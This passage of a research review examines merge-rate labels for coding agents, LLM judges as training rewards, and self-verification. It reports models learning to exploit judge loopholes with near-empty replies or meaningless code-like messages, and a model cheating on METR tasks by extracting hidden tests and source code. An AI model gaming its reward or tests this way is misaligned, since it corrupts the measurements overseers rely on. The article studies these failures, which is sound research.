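|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 191 | 79% | 84.3% |
| Codex | 5,954 | 91% | 73.5% |
| Cursor | 521 | 55% | 63.9% |
| Copilot | 1,218 | 70% | 59.6% |
| Devin | 1,346 | 38% | 43.0% |

The adjustment moves Claude Code above Codex, and Cursor above Copilot. Neither difference is statistically significant, but Codex's 17-point drop shows how much of its raw rate comes from a few repositories that merge nearly everything it submits.

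Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' data can't establish their suggestion that Claude Code performs better even in larger and more complex projects. The five agents' repository counts add up to 348, and there are 309 different repositories, so at most 39 hosted more than one agent. The model therefore compares agents mostly across different projects, on the assumption that a project's leniency is unrelated to which agent it uses. If Claude Code's users happen to run more lenient projects, that leniency will raise the model's estimate of the agent's performance.

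### Two invented agents

An example with known quality shows how far a merge rate can mislead. Agents A and B each open 1,000 pull requests. Some are small changes to lenient repositories, which merge 95 percent of sound changes and 80 percent of faulty ones. The rest are large changes to strict repositories, which merge 60 percent of sound changes and 10 percent of faulty ones.

| Agent and setting | Requests | Sound | Merged |
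|---|---|---|---|
| A, small and lenient | 200 | 180 (90%) | 187 (94%) |
| A, large and strict | 800 | 560 (70%) | 360 (45%) |
| A, total | 1,000 | 740 (74%) | 547 (55%) |
| B, small and lenient | 800 | 600 (75%) | 730 (91%) |
| B, large and strict | 200 | 80 (40%) | 60 (30%) |
| B, total | 1,000 | 680 (68%) | 790 (79%) |

Agent B's patches are worse in both settings and overall, but its merge rate is 24 points higher because it does most of its work in the setting where nearly everything gets merged. Comparing the agents within each setting ranks them correctly.

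It doesn't restore the correct size of the gap between A and B, though. In the lenient repositories, A's patches are sound 15 points more often than B's, but its merge rate is only about 2 points higher. Knowing that a change was merged there raises the chance that it is sound from 78 to 81 percent, compared with 64 to 91 percent in the strict repositories. A critic that predicted these merges perfectly would also score a faulty small change to a lenient repository (0.80) above a sound large change to a strict one (0.60).

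### Predicting merges without judging the code

In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) used 64 features to predict which of 33,596 agent pull requests and 6,618 human ones were merged. Their logistic regressions had an AUC of 0.960 for agents and 0.878 for humans. The features cover the size of the change, the description, the submitter, the repository, linked issues and the review, but none measures whether the code works.

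The six features of the submitter account for 76 percent of the explanatory power for agents' pull requests and 69 percent for humans'. The most important is whether the same person submitted and integrated the request. When that was the case, the odds of a merge were 5,419 times as high for agents' requests and 219 times as high for humans'. The same person did both for 77.5 percent of merged agent requests and 57.6 percent of merged human ones.

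A factor as large as 5,419 is suspicious. Nobody knows who will integrate a request until it has been decided, and an open request, which Yoshioka and colleagues count as unmerged, has no integrator. The feature therefore probably contains part of the merge decision it is used to predict. Results for individual agents fit this explanation. The AUC is 0.997 for Codex, whose operators usually merge its work themselves, but only 0.775 for Copilot and 0.810 for Devin, which submit from bot accounts.

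Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Mining of Heterogeneous AI Coding-Agent Data*, ran a stricter test on the 71,677 pull requests in the later version of AIDev. They predicted merges using only what is known when a request opens (the agent, the type of task suggested by the title, and the number of earlier agent requests in the repository) and reached an AUC of 0.741. The AUC was 0.710 on repositories the model had not seen and 0.641 when they trained on earlier requests and tested on later ones. OpenHands' critics, which read the agent's whole record of work, reached at most 0.64 on merges in their own data. The datasets differ too much to rank the two approaches, but a model can clearly reach an AUC of about 0.64 without reading any code.

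### Reversals and open requests

Pooling agents can even reverse the direction of an association. Some agents add a line to their commits that names a co-author. Yu, Liu and Zhang found that requests with this line had a merge rate of 55.6 percent, compared with 77.5 percent for those without it. But Codex supplies half of the requests, has a merge rate of 82.9 percent, and almost never adds the line, so most requests without the line come from Codex. When Codex is excluded, the merge rate is 23.7 points higher for requests with the line than for those without it.

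The second figure doesn't show a benefit of co-authorship either, because Copilot requests without the line are mostly drafts with a single commit. Among requests with several commits in the same repository, the difference for Copilot is about one point and not significant. The line's coefficient is −1.09 in a regression on basic features of the request and +1.44 after controls for agent, repository and workflow. A critic that takes commit messages as input may learn a positive or negative weight for the line, depending on the mix of agents in its training data. Transfer between agents can fail completely, as when a model trained on the other five agents had an AUC of 0.422 on Codex, worse than guessing.

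Treating open requests as unmerged introduces another error. They make up 8.3 percent of this dataset, and excluding them raises the overall merge rate from 67.6 to about 74 percent and shrinks the co-author gap from 21.8 to 16.3 points. The smaller gap implies that roughly 14 percent of requests with a co-author line were still open, compared with 4 percent of those without one. Many of the open requests may be merged later, but a critic trained on the snapshot would learn to score them as failures.

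### Merged fixes that do not deliver

Performance fixes are a useful test case because anyone can measure their effect by running the old and new code. Qi and colleagues selected 1,262 such fixes in 582 repositories from the 71,677 requests, first with a text filter, then with language models, and finally by reading them. Of the 1,105 closed fixes, 57 percent had been merged.

The best predictor of whether a performance fix was merged was the repository's past merge rate for agents' requests. Repositories that had merged at most 40 percent of earlier agent requests merged 33 percent of the fixes, while those that had merged more than about 90 percent merged 84 percent. Once the agent was taken into account, the cause of the slowness, the presence of tests and an attached measurement made no detectable difference. Rejected fixes had much longer descriptions, but only because Copilot and Devin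 write long descriptions and have lower merge rates than Codex, which writes about 40 words.

Deletions averaged 26 percent of the changed lines in merged fixes and 15 percent in rejected ones. The difference appeared separately for Copilot, Codex and Devin, and in 50 of the 74 repositories that had both merged and rejected a fix. With other factors held constant, each additional ten percentage points of deletions was associated with 1.3 times the odds of a merge. Repositories that rarely merge agents' work showed no clear association.

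The likely reason is that fixes with many deletions replace existing code, while fixes with few deletions add new code beside it. Copilot proposed a new caching service for the GitButler project, adding 175 lines and deleting 13. The maintainer closed the pull request within 90 minutes because the project already had a cache. In the assistant-ui project, Devin cached values by rewriting existing lines, adding 56 and deleting 45, and the project merged the change after 19 minutes.

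The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes to find out whether they worked. Eighteen delivered the improvement they claimed, three improved performance by less, and nine made no significant difference or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention. One, in a permission system, let a failed rule for a junior role override a permission inherited from a senior one. The sample favours small, self-contained fixes whose gains vanish easily, so 9 in 30 may overstate the failure rate.

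Of 23 rejected fixes, only six achieved at least half the claimed improvement (or a clear speed-up where the request gave no number). The researchers draw no conclusion about whether maintainers choose well, because they picked the two samples differently and measured them by different rules.

### Diff size as output, predictor and cue

Changed lines are easy to count, and people sometimes use them to measure how much work an agent has done. But a few unusual pull requests can dominate the total. In the data behind *Will It Survive?*, a single pull request added 42 percent of Devin's lines. Copied libraries and machine-generated files made up about a third of the human lines but under 4 percent of those from the other four agents, so comparisons of human and agent output depend heavily on whether these files are counted. Counting added lines would also give the rejected caching service three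 times the score of the merged fix in assistant-ui.

Diff size predicts merging only weakly. Merged performance fixes had a median of 90 changed lines, compared with 159 for rejected ones. Looking at each agent separately, Qi and colleagues found this difference for Copilot but not for Codex or Devin. In Yoshioka and colleagues' models, size and commit features together account for about 4 percent of the explanatory power for both agents and humans. Some of that reflects the review itself, because interested reviewers ask for revisions, which add commits.

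A critic can still learn size as a cue, because its input includes the whole patch. In the example of agents A and B, suppose a critic gives every small change the same score and every large change a lower one. Its AUC is 0.78 against merges but only 0.58 against soundness. A developer who checked it only on held-out merges would think it was fairly good. When used to choose among several attempts at the same task, it would favour the shortest, which might be the one that leaves out an awkward case, such as the year 1900 in the first section's calendar bug.

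The evidence that short patches are better is weak. In 40 pairs, each a merged and a rejected fix by the same agent in the same repository, the merged fix was the smaller one 23 times, about what chance would produce. It had the larger share of deletions 24 times.

### Rewards for merges or lines

If developers reward an agent for its merge rate, the agent can raise that rate without writing better code. In the invented example, agent B could go from 79 to 91 percent by declining all large tasks. An agent could also favour repositories that merge everything, split one change into several pull requests, or only fix spelling in documentation. If developers reward it for the number of lines, it could copy code instead of reusing it, add unnecessary layers, or commit generated files.

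Training directly on merges would be awkward, because reinforcement learning typically compares many attempts at the same task and a maintainer merges at most one. Developers would more likely train a critic to predict merges and use its scores as the reward. The agent would then optimise for whatever the critic had learned, including patch length and the style of agents with lenient users. Deleting more lines would be another easy way to raise the score, though Qi and colleagues stress that nobody has tested whether changing a patch's shape affects whether it is merged.

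All of this is a prediction, because none of the studies here trained an agent on merges or line counts, or observed one choosing easy repositories to improve its record. The researchers did, however, find pull requests with unfounded claims. One described a change that was missing from its diff, and another supported its speed-up with a profile that used the same version of the code for "before" and "after". Both were rejected, and no evidence links either to a reward for merging. Persuasive writing didn't seem to help, since numerical claims and enthusiastic wording were equally common in merged and rejected fixes from the same agent.

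### After the merge

People don't seem to rewrite agents' code soon after it is merged, though one might expect them to if merging let through a lot of poor code. *Will It Survive?* followed merged lines until the end of 2025, by which time people had modified 28.0 percent of agents' lines and 34.5 percent of human ones. Within the same repository, the rate of modification was 17 percent lower for agents' lines when every pull request had equal weight. The difference wasn't significant when every line had equal weight, and there was none in the first two weeks. Bug fixes made up similar shares of the commits that changed agents' and human lines (35.6 and 32.5 percent). As the paper points out, code may also stay unmodified because nobody has found its defects yet.

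Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent requests with the same number of merged human ones and found that agents' changes introduced bugs about as often or less often. This comparison covers only merged requests. In five repositories with many requests from both groups, Qi and colleagues found that someone other than the author approved 35 percent of agents' requests and 53 percent of human ones. If reviewers are stricter with agents, merged agent code could be as reliable as merged human code even if agents' submissions were worse on average.

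At the company with the mandate, pull requests per developer rose to 1.8 times their earlier level and requests that revert an earlier change rose to 1.4 times theirs, while the merge rate stayed flat. Reverts per request therefore fell by about a fifth. That is mildly reassuring, but a fault is reverted only if someone notices it, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the requests. The flat merge rate is also hard to interpret. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* reports that automated reviews rose from about 19 to 84 percent of requests over the same period. A merge at the end of the study therefore often recorded a different kind of decision from one at the start, but a critic trained on both would treat them as the same label.

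Releases are a further step away from the code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and compared adopters with similar developers. Commits rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, 140 percent once developers also had interactive agents, and 180 percent with autonomous agents. With autonomous agents, the number of projects rose by only 50 percent and releases by 30 percent, so developers made about 2.2 times as many commits per release as before. Line counts exaggerate the gain even more. Quartz (2026), describing the same paper, reports a 741 percent increase in lines written with conversational assistants.

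Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human work that AI has not sped up, such as deciding what to build and checking it. These figures do not show that the additional code is bad, since a larger release may contain more improvements. But the study found no increase in total app use across four marketplaces, despite a moderate rise in new apps. A team that reported commits or lines of code as its productivity would greatly overstate what reached users.

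### The case for merge labels

Merge labels take almost no effort to collect. AIDev contains tens of thousands of them with full review histories, while METR's study of benchmark patches needed four maintainers to judge 296 patches. The people who merge usually have a stake in the result because they will have to maintain the code. They can also reject a change because it duplicates something or nobody wants it, which a test suite can't do.

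There is some evidence that merge decisions reflect quality when the circumstances are equal. Qi and colleagues showed a Claude Opus model the 40 pairs of fixes from the same repository and agent, without the outcomes, and asked which it would merge. It chose the merged fix in 33 pairs, far above chance and well above the results from using diff size or deletions. It often chose that fix because it was easier to read or its claims were more careful. The true agreement is probably lower, because the model may have seen some of these requests in training and some merged fixes had already been improved in review.

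Merge decisions would be better labels if they came from someone other than the pull request's author, in repositories that merge some of agents' requests and reject others. Developers could leave out open requests, automatic closures and changes that people had substantially rewritten, and compare requests only within the same repository and agent. These restrictions would exclude most of the data. Of the 502 repositories in the performance-fix data, 74 had both a merged fix and a rejected one.

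## Training a model against an LLM judge

A maintainer rules on each pull request once, but reinforcement learning needs verdicts on tens of thousands of answers, which an LLM judge can supply. The model in training may happen to write an answer that the judge wrongly accepts, and the reward then makes it write more answers like that one. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which of a judge's errors a model will come to exploit.

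### A judge as the only reward

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters, was trained on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. At every training step, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the reference answer and accepted or rejected it, and this verdict was the only reward.

Training used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which normalises rewards within each group of eight answers, as Shum and colleagues did with their coding agents. An answer's normalised reward is called its advantage, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

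The gold label came from a simple program that compares the final answer with the reference. The program agreed with a hand check on 195 of 200 answers, and the other five were correct but in the wrong format.

Some judges accept replies that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges on 471 problems, using 14 near-empty or formulaic reply patterns from earlier research. One small judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4 percent of the problems. Larger or newer judges were not always as resistant. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a 2026 model with 35 billion parameters, accepted one near-empty reply on 84.7 percent of the problems, though it rejected nearly everything else.

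### Exposure

Training can only reinforce replies that the model writes, so a list of what the judge wrongly accepts is not enough to predict exploitation. Lyu and colleagues therefore define a pattern's exposure as the rate at which the model produces it times the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the 256 answers in a step gives the expected number of rewards for the pattern per step at the start of training.

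Suppose the model produces 256 answers per training step. Pattern A appears in 2 percent of them and the judge accepts it 60 percent of the time, so it is rewarded about 256 × 0.02 × 0.6 = 3.1 times per step. Pattern B appears in 1 percent and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, so it is rewarded about 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 2.3 times per step. An audit that measured only the judge's acceptance rates would rank B as the greater danger, but training rewards A more often.

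If exploitation begins after a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling the exposure should halve the time before it begins. The results came close to this. The exploited patterns had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation began. On the researchers' fitted curve, exploitation starts at about step 89 for A and would start at about step 119 with B's exposure.

B could still replace A later. Once A makes up most of the answers, the judge accepts about 60 percent of each group, so A's answers score about average and gain little more. The judge accepts 90 percent of B's answers, so they still score above average. Six of the researchers' runs had a second exploit of this sort, and in all six the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first. Exposure measured before training predicts only which pattern comes first.

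### The 36 runs

The untrained model produced the 14 patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so even a judge that accepted them all would have rewarded them fewer than 0.03 times per step. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by first fine-tuning the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3, 1.2 or 4 percent of the examples, and the shares rotated across three versions of the starting model, so runs against the same judge could start with different exposure to the same pattern.

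They counted a pattern as exploited when wrong answers of that type that the judge accepted had risen by at least 5 percentage points, at two checks in a row, on problems outside the training set. The runs divide as follows:

| Judges | Problems | Patterns planted | Runs with exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four main judges | Hard | Yes | 7 of 12 |
| Four main judges | Easy | Yes | 0 of 12 |
| Three further judges | Hard | Yes | 5 of 9 |
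| One of the main judges | Hard | No | 0 of 3 |

In all 12 runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which is the rate at which the model produced a pattern multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The first pattern exploited had the highest acceptance rate in only six of these runs and the highest production rate in only two. In five runs, it ranked highest on neither rate.

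These 12 runs share three starting models, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six later runs, each with its own starting model, are better evidence. In each run, the researchers planted only two patterns, which together appeared in 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. They chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two rates gave different predictions, and they recorded their predictions before training. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs, although exploitation began earlier than predicted, after about two-thirds of the expected time.

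In four more runs, they blocked one pattern with a fixed rule, as a developer might after discovering a loophole. Exposure predicted the first exploit in three of these runs, while the judge's acceptance rate predicted it in none. Blocking the pattern that the model had previously exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in another, because the model was already close to exploiting another pattern.

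The pattern that earns the most rewards spreads first, which is not very surprising because the algorithm reinforces what is rewarded. The more useful finding is that a developer can measure both rates beforehand, and that they stay informative long enough to matter. Lyu and colleagues needed only 4,000 answers, about 5 percent of what the model writes in one training run, to estimate how often it produced each pattern.

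### The more accurate judge

Earlier researchers had fine-tuned one of the judges, R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, from another, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to make it better at checking answers. Its static accuracy, measured on 1,000 of the model's own answers before training, was 0.979, compared with 0.933 for the base judge. Yet on hard problems the model exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the base judge in one of three.

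Static accuracy doesn't reveal the problem because nearly all of the model's ordinary answers are real attempts at a solution. The fine-tuned judge was better at grading those, but it accepted two of the near-empty or formulaic replies on 63 and 61 percent of problems, compared with 13 and 37 percent for the base judge. Each pair of runs used the same starting model, so the difference can't be due to how often that model produced each pattern. There were only three runs per judge, but the outcomes are consistent with the exposures. The model exploited the base judge only in the run where the judge's highest exposure passed 1.92, the lowest level at which any pattern was exploited in the main runs.

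### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

The researchers called a problem hard if the untrained model solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and easy if it solved it five to seven times. Group normalisation gives an accepted answer a larger advantage on a hard problem, because fewer of the other answers in its group earn a reward. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers, each accepted one has an advantage of

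√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

An accepted answer's advantage is 2.47 if the judge accepts one of eight answers, and 0.54 if it accepts six. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19 to 23 percent of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67 percent of answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones.

Training also makes a pattern less likely each time the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts the pattern with probability f and the model's other answers with probability q, the pattern's average advantage is approximately (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), which is positive only if f > q. The table uses q = 0.21 for hard problems and 0.64 for easy ones.

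| Judge accepts the pattern | Average advantage, hard problems | Average advantage, easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | +0.22 | −0.71 |
| 60% of the time | +0.96 | −0.08 |
| 90% of the time | +1.69 | +0.54 |

On easy problems, pattern A from the earlier example does slightly worse than an honest attempt, so training makes it rarer. On hard problems, most honest attempts fail and A does much better. Pattern B keeps a positive advantage even on easy problems, so in a longer run the model might learn to exploit it there too. Difficulty may not be the whole explanation, because the easy and hard problems came from somewhat different sources and no run used problems from only one source.

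### An unplanned exploit in Gaia2

The experiment covers one small model, one algorithm, 300 training steps and 14 known patterns. The planted replies made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, and the three runs without them produced no exploitation. Lyu and colleagues have good evidence about which planted loophole a model exploits first, but little about how often models exploit judges without planted examples. A larger model might also produce exploits that fit none of the 14 patterns, and the researchers' detectors would miss them.

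In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a case that nobody set up deliberately. Gaia2 is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as sending messages or booking cabs. Its verifier checks every action that changes something in the simulation against a reference list. It requires an exact match for details such as which email the agent answered, and uses an LLM judge for free text.

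When the researchers used this verifier as a training reward, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code-like text. The messages contained no meaningful information, but the judge accepted them. This happened on search tasks, where the agent only has to send the user one answer, so the exact checks had no other actions to check. The researchers added a task-independent check on message style and saw no further exploitation in follow-up experiments.

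Froger and colleagues also tested the verifier on 450 hand-labelled records of agents' work. It agreed with the human labels 98 percent of the time, and 99 percent of the records it accepted were correct. For an LLM judge without the exact checks, the figures were 72 and 53 percent. The records came from agents running on various models, apparently not from agents trained against the verifier. The test therefore shows that the verifier works well on ordinary attempts, but not that it would stay accurate when a model is trained against it.

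### Test suites with natural gaps

A test suite can also have loopholes, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* found that they did little damage. This preregistered study compared training on the original MBPP tests with training on the additional MBPP+ tests. The researcher trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 exercises for 400 steps, with five runs for each set of tests. On exercises outside the training set, models trained with the additional tests had a pass rate 0.20 percentage points higher. The upper confidence limit for this difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin set in advance.

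The weak tests inflated the reward. Models trained on them earned 8.37 points more during training than those trained on the additional tests, without a matching gain in ability. A check of 16 programs per exercise before training predicted well on which exercises this would happen. On exercises where the check had found a gap, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

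The researcher examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests and confirmed bugs in 47.6 percent, with an uncertainty range of 36 to 61 percent. Most of the rest had failed because of problems such as faulty additional tests or invalid inputs. For two other model families, the share with confirmed bugs was 45 and 63 percent.

In 12 to 14 percent of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the additional tests, so all the reward in those groups went to programs that failed them. The share of reward going to such programs didn't grow during training, even when it was continued to 800 steps. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, which suggests that the original tests missed errors the models were already making and that training had not taught the models to look for gaps in the tests.

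One likely reason for the contrast with Lyu and colleagues' experiment is that a bug that passes the tests for one exercise usually won't work on another, so the model has to learn each exploit separately. A near-empty reply that fools a judge, however, can earn rewards on hundreds of problems. Wrong programs that pass the tests also earn the same reward as correct ones, so training doesn't favor the wrong ones where both occur.

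### The case that noisy rewards are good enough

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* argues that training can succeed even when many verdicts are wrong. In the main experiment, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter model on MBPP exercises, with 16 answers per exercise. For each exercise, there was a fixed probability that they reversed the test results of all 16 answers. Late in training, the score on separate exercises was within one percentage point of the score without reversals at reversal rates up to 20 percent, and about two points lower at 30 percent. The best score in each run fell from an average of 90.0 percent without reversals to 81.7 percent at a 40 percent rate and 59.9 percent at a 50 percent rate.

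The mathematics explains why low rates do so little harm. Reversing all results in a group turns every advantage A into −A. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 0.2, the average is 60 percent as large but still points in the right direction, so the model learns more slowly without learning anything false. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, generalizes this result to errors that depend only on whether the answer is correct. These errors multiply the training signal by Youden's index, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate.

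Reversing the verdicts on whole groups is also a fairly mild kind of noise. Reversing the verdicts on individual answers changes which answers in a group look better than others, as real judges' mistakes do. At a rate of 10 percent, reversing individual verdicts lowered the best score to 86.4 percent in two runs, compared with about 89 percent for whole groups.

In two other runs, the researchers replaced the tests with LLM judges, whose mistakes are less random. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score was 87.1 percent. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at only 70.4 percent and then declined, while the reward from the judge kept rising. This resembles the overoptimisation seen with learned reward models. Both judges accepted more than 90 percent of correct results, but the smaller one accepted many more wrong ones. There was only one run per judge, so the results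 suggest a risk but don't establish how good a judge has to be.

The experiments therefore tested different kinds of error:

| Experiment | Source of errors | Does the error recur for the same answer? | Can one trick work on many tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Flaws in existing LLM judges | Usually | Yes |
| Froger and colleagues | A flaw in the verifier's LLM judge | Probably | Yes, on search tasks |
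| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Missing tests | Yes | Rarely |
| *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, main experiment | Random reversals | No | No |

*Checking the Checkers* calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. A judge with a 20 percent false positive rate may therefore be unsafe, even though training can tolerate 20 percent random noise. A judge that reliably accepts a single empty phrase can have a very low error rate on ordinary answers and still ruin a training run.

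*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) compared random and systematic errors by adding each to a verifier. Random errors only delayed learning, as did systematically rejecting some correct answers. Systematically accepting wrong answers was worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were nearly right, or wrong answers containing a certain word, the model stopped improving at a lower level than with a verifier without added errors. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing a different word, performance collapsed. These patterns held across three random seeds and were similar with other training algorithms.

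The gaps in the MBPP tests were persistent but did little measurable harm, so persistence alone doesn't make an error dangerous. Persistent errors seem more dangerous when one easily repeated kind of answer can trigger them on many tasks. This is the best reading of the combined results, not an established rule, because no single experiment has varied these properties separately.

### Measuring a model that exploits its tests

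Exploits also distort measurements of what a finished model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half of the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test suite has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day.

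METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, to score better without solving the task as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent set-up. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts:

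| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

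OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. The post does not show that GPT-5.6 Sol learned to cheat from faulty training rewards, and METR notes that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. METR would have to close the loopholes and rerun the affected tasks to find out what the model can do without cheating.

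## Models that score their own work

A developer who has no answer key and no trained judge can ask a model to check its own answers. This takes little extra work, and coding agents do it routinely when they test or reread a patch before finishing. But the model may make the same mistakes when checking as when writing. For example, a model that treats 1900 as a leap year may write a date function with that error, then approve the function because it checks the output against the same wrong rule.

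### The cost of shared errors

Suppose a model answers 40 percent of questions correctly, and a verifier accepts 90 percent of the correct answers. If the verifier also accepts 10 percent of the wrong ones, 86 percent of the answers kept by rejection sampling are correct (0.36/(0.36 + 0.06)). If it accepts half of the wrong ones, 55 percent are correct (0.36/(0.36 + 0.30)).

A verifier's false positive rate can depend on whose answers it checks. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of the mistakes it would make itself and 10 percent of all others, its rate may stay near 10 percent on an unrelated model's answers, because it would make few of the same mistakes. On its own answers, it may repeat half of the mistakes when checking, which raises the rate to 50 percent. A developer who had tested the verifier only on the other model's answers would expect an accuracy of 86 percent but get 55 percent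 on the verifier's own. Generating more answers or calling the verifier repeatedly would not help.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured these rates for ten agents that solve tasks through a command line. LLM judges marked the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution, and noted whether the agent's later checks found a fault. The researchers then replayed the commands up to that point and ran the benchmark's official evaluator on the result.

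The agents checked their first solution 99.5 percent of the time. On average, the checks passed 90 percent of correct solutions, but they caught only 61 percent of wrong ones and passed nearly all the rest. Of the solutions that passed, 52 percent were correct. These averages imply that about 31 percent of first solutions were correct. If 40 percent had been correct, as in the example above, the same error rates would mean that 61 percent of the solutions that passed were correct.

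The experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from using the same model in both roles, because no other model checked the same solutions. Research on self-preference makes this kind of comparison.

### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over equally good ones from elsewhere. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise 2,000 news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those of the other models and of humans. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, because the judges were sensitive to position. (GPT-4 reversed its choice on 25 percent of pairs when the order changed, and Llama 2 on 89 percent.)

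When two models judged the same pairs of summaries, one written by each, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 1. If the models had agreed on quality, their preferences would have added up to exactly 1, since a preference of 0.6 for one summary leaves 0.4 for the other. Better writing by one model therefore can't explain the result.

GPT-4 could also tell its own summaries from the others with 73.5 percent accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose roughly in line with their ability to recognise them. The researchers suspected that recognition causes the preference, but said that the correlation alone doesn't prove it.

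Later studies compare judges' scores with an independent measure of quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three other models as gold judges, and finds that a judge's response style and post-training data both affect its bias. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family, or models that behave like them.

Even when a gold label shows which answer is right, a judge's guesses can look like self-preference. A judge that answered a question wrongly often can't tell which of two answers to it is right, so it will pick its own wrong answer fairly often just by guessing. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) corrected for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. They counted only the difference in how often the judge picked each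 one as self-preference.

They reran four earlier studies this way, including *Beyond the Surface* and the work of Panickssery and colleagues, with 37,448 comparisons in total. On average, only 10.4 percent of the bias originally measured remained. The table shows how often some of the judges chose the worse of two answers. The third column is the difference between the other two.

| Judge and task | Own inferior answer | Another model's inferior answer | Difference (points) |
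|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MBPP+ | 25.8% | 15.5% | +10.3 |
| GPT-4, XSUM news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The last row is from the rerun of the 2024 summary experiment. GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior summaries, so its apparent self-preference disappears. However, GPT-5 supplied the gold labels, and there were only 104 pairs. Larger models tended to keep more of their bias, but they also make fewer mistakes to test it on. The Qwen2.5-72B figure for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, is based on 50 questions.

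The 90 percent that Roytburg and colleagues removed still matters to a developer who relies on self-checking. On the MMLU questions that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it preferred another model's wrong answer to a correct one 43 percent of the time, which is close to chance. A model is a poor judge on the questions where it most needs checking, whoever wrote the answer. Using a second model as the judge helps only if that model fails on different questions.

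### Judging work in the same conversation

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rate the same work differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. In one condition, a model wrote a patch and then rated it in the same reply or the next one. In the other, the model rated the same patch in a new conversation, where the user supplied it. Across coding and computer-use tasks, models generally rated work higher when it appeared as their own earlier output.

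The leniency was greatest for bad patches, which makes it harder to separate good ones from bad. When the model rated its patches for SWE-bench issues in a new conversation, the ratings had an AUC of 0.99 against the test results. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated its patch in the next reply, and to 0.89 when it did so in the same reply as the patch. An AUC of 0.99 is far above what trained critics achieve on SWE-bench, so these patches were probably unusually easy to judge. In another setting, where hidden instructions in the code had led the model to write an insecure patch, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as its own work.

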